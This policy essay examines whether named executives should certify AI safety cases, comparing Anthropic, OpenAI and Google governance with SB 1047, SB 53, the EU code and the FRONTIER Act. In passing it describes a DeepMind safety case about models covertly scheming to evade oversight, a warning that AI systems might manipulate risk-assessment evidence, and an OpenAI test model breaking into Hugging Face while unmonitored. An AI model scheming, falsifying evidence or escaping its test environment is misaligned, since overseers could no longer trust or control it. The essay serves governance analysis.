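# Certification of AI safety by a named executive, and how sign-off has worked in other high-risk industries

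## What it means for an executive to certify safety

Under proposed executive certification of AI safety, a named senior officer of an AI company would sign a statement that one of the company's systems is safe enough to build, use or release, and would be held personally responsible if the statement turned out to be false. The idea comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives of American public companies to personally certify their companies' accounts. In The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019), Blazer and Coglianese proposed a similar requirement for aircraft makers after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes one for AI developers, along with independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls.

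Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) has built a new model and wants to sell access to it. Ruth Hallam, its chief technology officer, signs one sentence: "I certify that the safety case for this model is sound." The example is invented, and the sentence is deliberately bare. It might be as strong a commitment as it sounds, or it might commit her to almost nothing.

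### The safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one that would fit Hallam's model. Its main claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The setting is open access, in which anyone with a free account can use the model and an automated monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to do that much harm even if it tries, by listing dangerous capabilities and arguing that the model has none of them to a worrying degree. The evidence is test results, reports from outsiders who attacked the model to find its weaknesses, and a record of how experts chose the danger levels.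 The case expires once the model has improved past a margin that the developer allowed for, and the developer then has to write a new one.

The reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Good test results aren't enough by themselves. Neither is proof that the company followed its safety framework, the published rules by which a frontier developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework covers all of the company's models, so a safety case for one of them has to explain why following the rules keeps that model's risk acceptable.

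Normally a team at the developer writes the case, a separate internal team or an outside body reviews it, and then senior management, the board or a regulator uses it to decide. Hallam belongs to the last group, so she is signing for an argument that other people wrote and checked.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had assured safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not make companies think through the safety of the whole system. The defence, aerospace and self-driving car industries adopted safety cases later. Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024, through papers by Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. and a research programme at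 the government body now called the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. An engineer's safety case begins at design and continues until the system is retired. The AI version is mostly an argument, made at release, that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout development, not because test flights ended without a crash. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case approves a conclusion without examining it, which is roughly what an official inquiry found in the case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether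 safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

DeepMind's published safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is the best available test of what a "sound" one requires. In it, DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes their findings. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident). It covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether that meant a research team or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind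 had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise.

DeepMind also argued that a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight would stop anything less skilled. The reviewers disagreed, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. They rated DeepMind's tests as moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, and as weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

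Nobody lied in any of this, and the reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a safety case that was unusually explicit about its own structure. Whether an executive could have certified it as sound depends on what "sound" means. In logic, a sound argument has true premises and a valid form, so its conclusion must be true. A court would have to decide whether Hallam had certified, in this strict sense, that her model is safe enough, or more loosely that competent people did a decent job.

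### Six parts of a certificate

Any certificate has six parts, and Hallam's leaves half of them blank.

| Part | In Hallam's certificate |
|---|---|
| Signatory: the identified person who signs | The chief technology officer |
| Proposition signed | "The safety case for this model is sound" |
| Knowledge standard: what the signatory must have known or checked | Not stated |
| Evidence beneath it | The safety case, and whatever her staff told her about it |
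| Penalty for a false statement | Not stated |
| Whoever checks it | Nobody named |

An engineer who ran the safety tests knows more about the results than the chief executive, but usually can't delay a launch. The chief executive can delay it, but has probably read only a summary. A draft of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on large AI models, would have had the chief technology officer or someone more senior sign, according to the California Legislature text. Blazer and Coglianese complained that only lower-level engineers and managers had taken part in certifying the 737 MAX. Under the transparency rules that Anthropic has proposed, the company certifies, and no individual has to sign.

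The proposition matters most. Compare three sentences that Hallam might sign instead.

"The model is safe" is a statement about the world, so it can be false even if everyone at the company was careful and honest. It also needs to specify what level of risk counts as safe. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could meet that test and badly fail the one-in-ten-million test.

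"The report is accurate" is a claim about a document, not about whether the model is safe. Hallam could honestly sign it even if the model had given substantial help with a biological weapon in testing and the company intended to release it anyway, as long as the report recorded both facts correctly.

"We followed our procedure" is a statement about the company's conduct. If the safety framework sets its danger threshold too high, or doesn't test for the capability that turns out to matter, Hallam can sign truthfully even though the model is dangerous. Anthropic's proposal is of this type, because the company certifies compliance with its own framework. An executive with good legal advice will usually prefer this statement, since it is the easiest of the three to verify and the least likely to be false.

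*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), draws a similar line between "compliance assurance", which means checking whether a developer keeps to its framework, and "adequacy assurance", which means checking whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. ARI would eventually let accredited private bodies assess compliance but would never let the government delegate the assessment of adequacy. Even adequacy assurance is a judgement on the rules rather than on Hallam's model.

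The meaning of a certificate also depends on its knowledge standard. If Hallam certifies soundness "to my knowledge", her statement is true as long as she doesn't know of a flaw, which gives her a reason not to ask. If she certifies it "after reasonable inquiry", her statement is false if she never inquired, even if the model is sound. If she uses no qualifier, even an honest mistake makes the certificate false. The FRONTIER Act's rule on developers' transparency reports is near the lenient end. It forbids knowingly inaccurate statements but excuses inaccurate ones made reasonably and in good faith.

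What Hallam can honestly say depends on the evidence. She cannot rerun the tests, so in practice she would rely on sub-certification, in which the heads of testing, security and monitoring each sign for their own part and her signature rests on theirs. Their signatures give her a documented basis for her own, but they also let her say that she relied on others, and the process does not require anyone to check how the parts fit together. Many of the problems that DeepMind's reviewers found were in how the parts fit together, specifically in the scope of the claim and in the steps from test results to conclusions.

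Penalties for false certification range from prison to a damaged reputation. The SB 1047 draft put the certificate under penalty of perjury, which would make a false certificate a crime by the person who signed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company pays civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for false transparency reports. If Hallam's statement carries no legal penalty, she still risks her reputation and perhaps her job, which may be enough to deter some executives from certifying falsely.

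Last, somebody has to be able to find out that the certificate is false. An internal review team knows the model but works for Hallam's employer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting a developer choose its outside auditor also creates a conflict of interest, and favors having insurers back the risk assessment with their own capital. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer choose and pay its compliance auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. Review also takes time. One round of comments on one safety case took four person-months, and a company about to launch a product will not want to wait long for a second round.

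### Certification and the things it resembles

Approval is a decision to go ahead. Hallam could approve the release while thinking the safety case mediocre, because a competitor is about to launch or she judges the risk worth taking. She could also certify the case as sound and then vote against release for another reason. Safety engineers use the term "risk owner" for the person who decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards or spend more on reducing it. The risk owner does not have to sign a statement that the facts behind the decision are true.

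Signing a promise is different from certifying a fact. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If a company later breaks that promise, it still did not make a false statement of fact when it signed.

An accountable executive is an officer the company names in advance to answer for an area. ARI's blueprint requires each developer to name one who is responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework. If Hallam held that post, she would answer for the framework all year, including for decisions she never saw. She might never sign a certificate about any particular model.

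An auditor gives an opinion from outside the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lead auditor signs the results of the yearly compliance audit. For the largest developers, a separate independent verifier with no financial stake in the developer also assesses whether the safeguards are adequate. The verifier's lead partner certifies that the assessment report is accurate and omits nothing material, and signs a further opinion on whether the developer's fixes are good enough. The bill therefore separates the accuracy of the report from the adequacy of the safeguards, even for outsiders. Audits are also moving fastest in practice. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor can say publicly that Hallam's safety case is weak, but Hallam has the authority to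 have it fixed or hold the model back.

With a licence, the state decides whether a company may proceed. Nuclear, rail and petrochemical regulators in some countries must approve a safety case before a company may build or operate. American AI developers faced something similar in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI called a "de facto" licensing scheme. A regulator could require Hallam's certificate as part of an application, but the regulator would still decide whether to grant the licence, and Hallam might argue afterwards that the regulator had agreed with her.

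Finally, the law can hold people liable when nobody has signed anything. A court can find a company negligent, or hold it strictly liable without finding knowledge, intent or negligence. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a safety case in retrospect to judge whether a developer was negligent in deploying a model. Blazer and Coglianese object that ordinary negligence claims come after the accident and that the chief executive doesn't personally pay the damages.

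### What a signature might do

Beyond what law and custom already provide, a signature might deter lying, make the signatory inquire before signing, and settle who is responsible afterwards. Blazer and Coglianese cite all three benefits. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, executives who knowingly certify false accounts face up to 20 years in prison and $5 million in fines. One company director said that the chief executive now "also wants a good audit", and an auditor recalled how easy it used to be for people to say "I wasn't involved in that". In a 2006 survey, 68% of auditors said that the certification requirement had improved the integrity of financial reporting. This is mild evidence, because it measures auditors' opinions and the Act had given auditors a great deal of work.

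For Hallam, deterrence looks like the weakest of these effects. It works on an officer who knows the safety case is bad and is tempted to sign anyway. The DeepMind review found vague claims and overconfident inferences, which an officer could sincerely certify. Inquiry is more promising, provided the knowledge standard requires it. Hallam would have caught two of the main problems the reviewers raised by spending an hour asking what "severe harm" means and exactly who will use the model. Blazer and Coglianese similarly answer the objection that chief executives lack the expertise to review hundreds of technical tests. They argue that chief executives can't check every bookkeeping entry either, but can choose capable people and oversee the controls.

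Establishing who is accountable is the simplest part of certification, since it requires only a named person and a statement clear enough to be proven wrong. But naming an individual may conflict with the recommendation by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues that developers write safety cases in a no-blame culture, with the organisation as the author. Hallam's certificate is formally compatible with that recommendation, because she signs the safety case and doesn't write it. Even so, an engineer may not record a doubt if they know it could become evidence against the chief technology officer.

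## Who approves safety judgements inside AI companies

Hallam's certificate has no counterpart in the procedures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published. Each company has somebody decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, but none has an officer sign a statement that the safety case is true or says what would happen to an officer whose statement turned out to be false. Anthropic comes closest, since its policy names the two officers who decide and lists what they receive before deciding.

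### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report assesses the risks that remain after the company's safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify them. It covers every model on public release, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. Approval takes four steps:

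1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.
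4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint directors to its board.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer also proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it, decides what unclear wording means, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. To limit misuse of this authority, the policy lets staff report a breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, or take a complaint about the officer to a board member. The board hears about all such reports every quarter.

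The four steps apply to risk reports, and Anthropic doesn't write a risk report for each launch. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require the same steps for that analysis. Approval of these releases therefore depends on the officer's general duty to approve development and deployment decisions. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish its analysis, and staff may be using the model in the meantime. A certificate attached only to the periodic report would therefore not cover some of the most important decisions.

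The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. But both must explicitly approve the report if an argument about "marginal risk", the risk a company adds to what other companies' models already pose, plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed. For example, a company could argue that releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons adds little danger because a rival already sells a similar one, even though the danger is high in absolute terms.

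Requiring further approval here is sensible, because a company with reckless competitors could use the marginal risk argument to justify releasing almost anything. The weak point is that the policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role". Questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough.

Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. The Trust can also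 request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers. It gained both powers in April 2026.

Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. The reviewers can only comment on the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust look at the report, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

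Two other groups of outsiders look at Anthropic's conduct. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether the resulting decisions were good. ARI calls this compliance assurance. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, according to its chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They could be much better placed than an annual reviewer to notice that a report is wrong. So could the company's own staff, although version 3.4 narrowed the group entitled to the wholly unredacted report from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

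### What the two officers are approving

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised as a series of numbered claims, many of them about likelihood. One is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and another is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The limitations include the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

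This is a reasonable way to write about uncertain risks, but it makes a certification that the report is true hard to enforce. Even if the catastrophe happened, the statement that Anthropic was somewhat likely to prevent it might still have been correct. A prosecutor would have to show that the officers didn't honestly hold the estimate or that they misdescribed the evidence for it. It would be more useful for an officer to certify that the report includes all the important evidence and that its probabilities are the ones the company's experts gave, because someone could check both claims.

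Changes in the evidence are also making sub-certification harder. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind risk assessments while being able to manipulate the evidence. The head of testing could then sign in good faith for results produced largely by the kind of system under test. The August report includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. This review may well catch mistakes, but Claude is not an independent verifier.

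### OpenAI and Google

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, lists twelve developers that have published frontier safety frameworks. They include Meta, xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Google differ from Anthropic in who makes the decisions and in how much they disclose about the process.

At OpenAI, the group that reviews the safety evidence is separate from the people who decide. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group assesses the remaining risk, recommends what safeguards the model needs, and advises "OpenAI Leadership" on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and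 the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI publishes the group's findings with each frontier release.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is close to the safety case with an expiry date that Buhl and colleagues sketched. Hallam's certificate would name a person, but the framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Both companies are subsidiaries, which can be fined but not imprisoned, and which have no reputation separate from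 their parent's.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google's staff must add the safety case to their assessment of the remaining risk. "The appropriate governance function" then has to find the risk acceptable before Google releases the model to outsiders or uses it internally in a high-risk way. The framework doesn't identify this function. Its one-paragraph section on governance says that Google has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities at all levels of the organisation, but doesn't list them.

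Google (2026) reports in its annual update on AI responsibility that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. This forum may be the governance function in question, or one of several. DeepMind's outside reviewers likewise couldn't tell whether anyone had used its safety case to make a decision. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges version 3.1 an improvement overall but calls its governance section "thin" and the external accountability limited.

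The table sets the three procedures against the six parts of a certificate, with a last row for what the public sees.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest thing to a signatory | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership" | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Proposition approved | The risk assessment is adequate and plans can proceed | The model is safe enough to deploy | The remaining risk is acceptable |
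| Knowledge standard | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Evidence beneath it | Risk report and comments on it | Two reports and the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Penalty for a false statement | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Whoever checks it | Board and Trust; outside reviewers in some cases | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Internal legal, compliance and safety reviews |
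| What the public sees | Risk report with redactions | Findings with each frontier release | Selected disclosures |

The blank rows are the requirements that would make an approval a certificate. Anthropic's chief executive has to receive the critics' comments but doesn't have to state that he has read them or asked about anything they raised. As for penalties, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when an investigation confirms a breach of its policy, but an officer who approves a badly mistaken report after following all four steps hasn't breached it. The board could still dismiss that officer, and the officer may have other legal duties.

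The companies also differ in how they treat marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. Google's framework lists the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' models among the ordinary factors in judging whether a misuse risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, if a report relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Officers at the two companies could therefore sign the same statement about "acceptable risk" and mean different things.

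Anthropic could introduce a certificate with very little reorganisation. Its two officers already make the decision, so they could sign a statement that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important. Google would first have to name a signatory.

### Breaches, disputes and rewrites

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes four departures from its policy during the policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update. Some evaluations omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic says all four posed minimal risk.

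In three of these cases, Anthropic changed the policy as part of the remedy. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the rules on test tasks, and acknowledged that it couldn't yet predict safety margins with confidence. For the missing techniques, it began tracking the gaps. An executive who had certified full compliance that year would have made a false statement because of a three-day delay. Whether weak testing had understated what the models could do was a more worrying question, and answering it would have required judgement. Certifying compliance also means less when the company can amend the rules, though Anthropic's board must approve amendments after consulting the Trust.

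Anthropic made the larger rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue misaligned goals. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not have this capability, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the requirement for an affirmative case.

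Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment that had attracted the most attention, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) gives the company's two main reasons. The first is that less careful developers would take the lead if Anthropic paused alone. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An officer certifying safety has the same incentive to find that the threshold hasn't quite been reached when an honest answer would stop a product launch.

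Williams and Freund, who write for the research institute GovAI, were negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think an honest account of a company's constraints is better than a promise it won't keep, and they value the new risk reports. They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic, which had let people believe a conditional commitment was binding. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could have required board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level, which would be "relatively low-cost".

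They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. But Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This pause is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered development. Management also seems to have used its own discretion rather than followed a new rule. Version 3.1 of the policy had made explicit that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the newest version.

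Google DeepMind (2025) said that a "corporate governance body" would review the safety case and would have to approve it before general release. Under the 2026 framework, the governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case is part of what it considers. The newer wording also covers high-risk internal use, but it is a weaker basis for certification because someone can accept a risk without endorsing the argument about how large it is.

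OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily.

In the summer of 2026, the framework did not prevent an unreleased OpenAI model from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on that model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Sign-off at launch would have come too late to stop the breach. A certificate would have had to cover the decision to test the model, and even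 then, an officer who also underestimated the model could have signed it sincerely.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given any model. OpenAI made this judgement, its most serious on safety to date, under the framework it had declared out of date two weeks earlier.

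Responsibility for such judgements was also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no one disputes that the work is divided by subject, and that OpenAI had not previously named the executive these leaders report to.

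## Certification in AI laws and bills

Nobody had to sign OpenAI's risk assessments, so checking who had signed them could not settle the company's dispute with the Financial Times. California had nearly required a signature two years before the dispute.

### SB 1047 and the threat of prison

The June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a bill better known as SB 1047, applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. It required the developer of such a model to send a certificate of compliance every year to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The certificate had to be "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer", under penalty of perjury. It had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, such as an ability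 to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, and assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it.

Hallam certifies only that her company followed the rules, but this certificate is more demanding than it looks. One of the rules was not to release a model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a catastrophe. By certifying compliance, Hallam would also have certified that no such risk remained, which is a judgement about safety.

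The draft set no knowledge standard for the yearly certificate, so perjury law would have supplied one. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a Californian prosecutor must prove that the defendant wilfully stated something was true while knowing it was false. Hallam would have committed perjury if she certified compliance knowing that her staff had skipped a required test, but not if she trusted a test that turned out to be bad. She would still have had some reason to check, because section 125 of California's Penal Code treats a person who states something without qualification, and doesn't know it to be true, as if they knew it was false. An honest belief is still a defence, but an officer who had signed without checking might have struggled to show that she held one.

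Opponents described the bill as much harsher. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress argued that developers would have to affirm, before they began testing a model, that it had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. The group said developers would have to imagine every harm that any user of any app built on the model might do, an impossible task, and could face a perjury charge and up to four years in prison if they failed. It quoted an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, in which a skilled hacker with poor English has a chatbot write a convincing email and uses it to steal a password from a wastewater plant. The chatbot's developer ends up under investigation for perjury. The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted a similar claim, that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate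 misuse.

Chamber of Progress had treated two separate certificates as one. The language about having no hazardous capability came from an optional exemption. A developer that believed its model was harmless could claim the exemption before training, avoid most of the bill's duties, and certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. It needed "reasonable assurance", which the draft defined as less than full or practical certainty. A developer that made a good-faith error would remain in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full rules. A developer that didn't want to make this certification could follow the full rules from the start.

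Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied to critics that "good faith mistakes are not perjury" and that incorrect predictions about a model's performance aren't either. He was right about the law, because the developer in Ball's example hasn't lied about anything.

A better argument against the perjury clause, which Brookings also mentions, was that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse it. After a disaster, a prosecutor would have good reason to search the company's email for a sign that the officer knew, and an investigation can ruin an innocent person's year even without a conviction. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even less often, because intent is so hard to prove. This should have reassured the bill's opponents, but also worried its supporters, because the clause was generating a great deal of opposition and a penalty so rarely imposed probably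 won't deter many liars.

### The signature survives

In August, Wiener removed the perjury clause from SB 1047, renamed the certificates "statements of compliance", and dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, so the statements would go to the state's Attorney General. Existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply to them. Calvin describes the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill.

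The bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a compliance statement every year. Unlike the June draft, it also required the statement to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and the contact details of any outsiders she had relied on.

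If Hallam had read only a four-page summary and spoken to nobody, the June draft would have let her sign without disclosing that. The final August bill would have required her to tell the Attorney General in writing. It didn't define how much checking was enough, but few executives would want to send that letter, and most would presumably read more first. If the main benefit of requiring a signature is that it makes the signatory inquire, the final bill's certificate was arguably better, even without the threat of prison.

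The bill was weaker in other ways. The Attorney General could seek the main civil penalty only for a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The bill had separate fines for outside auditors but none for the signing officer. Brookings thought that dropping the penalty of perjury might make little difference because perjury convictions are so rare.

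The developer also had up to 30 days after putting the model into use or on sale to submit the first statement. Hallam could therefore have signed for a model that customers had been using for a month. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it did not require anyone to sign a statement before release that the model met this standard.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people would use them. He did not give the officer's statement as a reason, so the veto is poor evidence that certification was politically impossible.

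### Laws since SB 1047

SB 1047 made senior staff responsible for the safety protocol and required an officer to sign the yearly statement and an outside lead auditor to sign the audit. Later lawmakers have mostly kept some version of the senior staff role or the auditor role. The table compares the two versions of SB 1047 with three sets of rules now in force and with the FRONTIER Act.

| Text | Person identified inside the company | Who signs | When a statement breaks the rules | Penalty on an individual for a false statement |
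|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Senior staff responsible for the protocol | Chief technology officer or above | The signatory knows it is false | Up to four years in prison |
| SB 1047 as passed | The same | The same officer, plus the lead auditor | Existing law on false documents applies | None aimed at the signing officer |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | It is materially false or misleading, unless reasonable and in good faith | None |
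| EU code of practice | Executives who own the risks | Nobody | The company gives the regulator incorrect or misleading information | None |
| China's algorithm filing rules | A person responsible for algorithm security, on the filing form | Nobody, under the rules themselves | The company conceals facts or files false material | None |
| FRONTIER Act | A contact for enquiries | Outside auditor and outside verifier | It is knowingly inaccurate, unless reasonable and in good faith | None |

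SB 53, California's replacement for SB 1047, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their own compliance. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which the company would pay even if an executive wrote the false statement herself. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This encourages some checking, because a company that hadn't looked at its own test results would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

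The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the three state laws as an emerging consensus that Congress should build on. It recommends that a federal law include measures such as risk evaluations, audits and whistleblower protection, but it does not list certification by an officer. ARI objects that the state laws do not guarantee that a company's framework is adequate.

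The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who within a company is responsible for risk. Developers use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer assigns responsibility for managing the most serious risks to members of top management who also run relevant parts of the business, such as research or product development. Other people handle oversight, monitoring and internal assurance. This is an accountable executive scheme, and quite a good one, because the executives responsible can delay a product. But they do not have to certify anything, and the company pays any fine (up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher).

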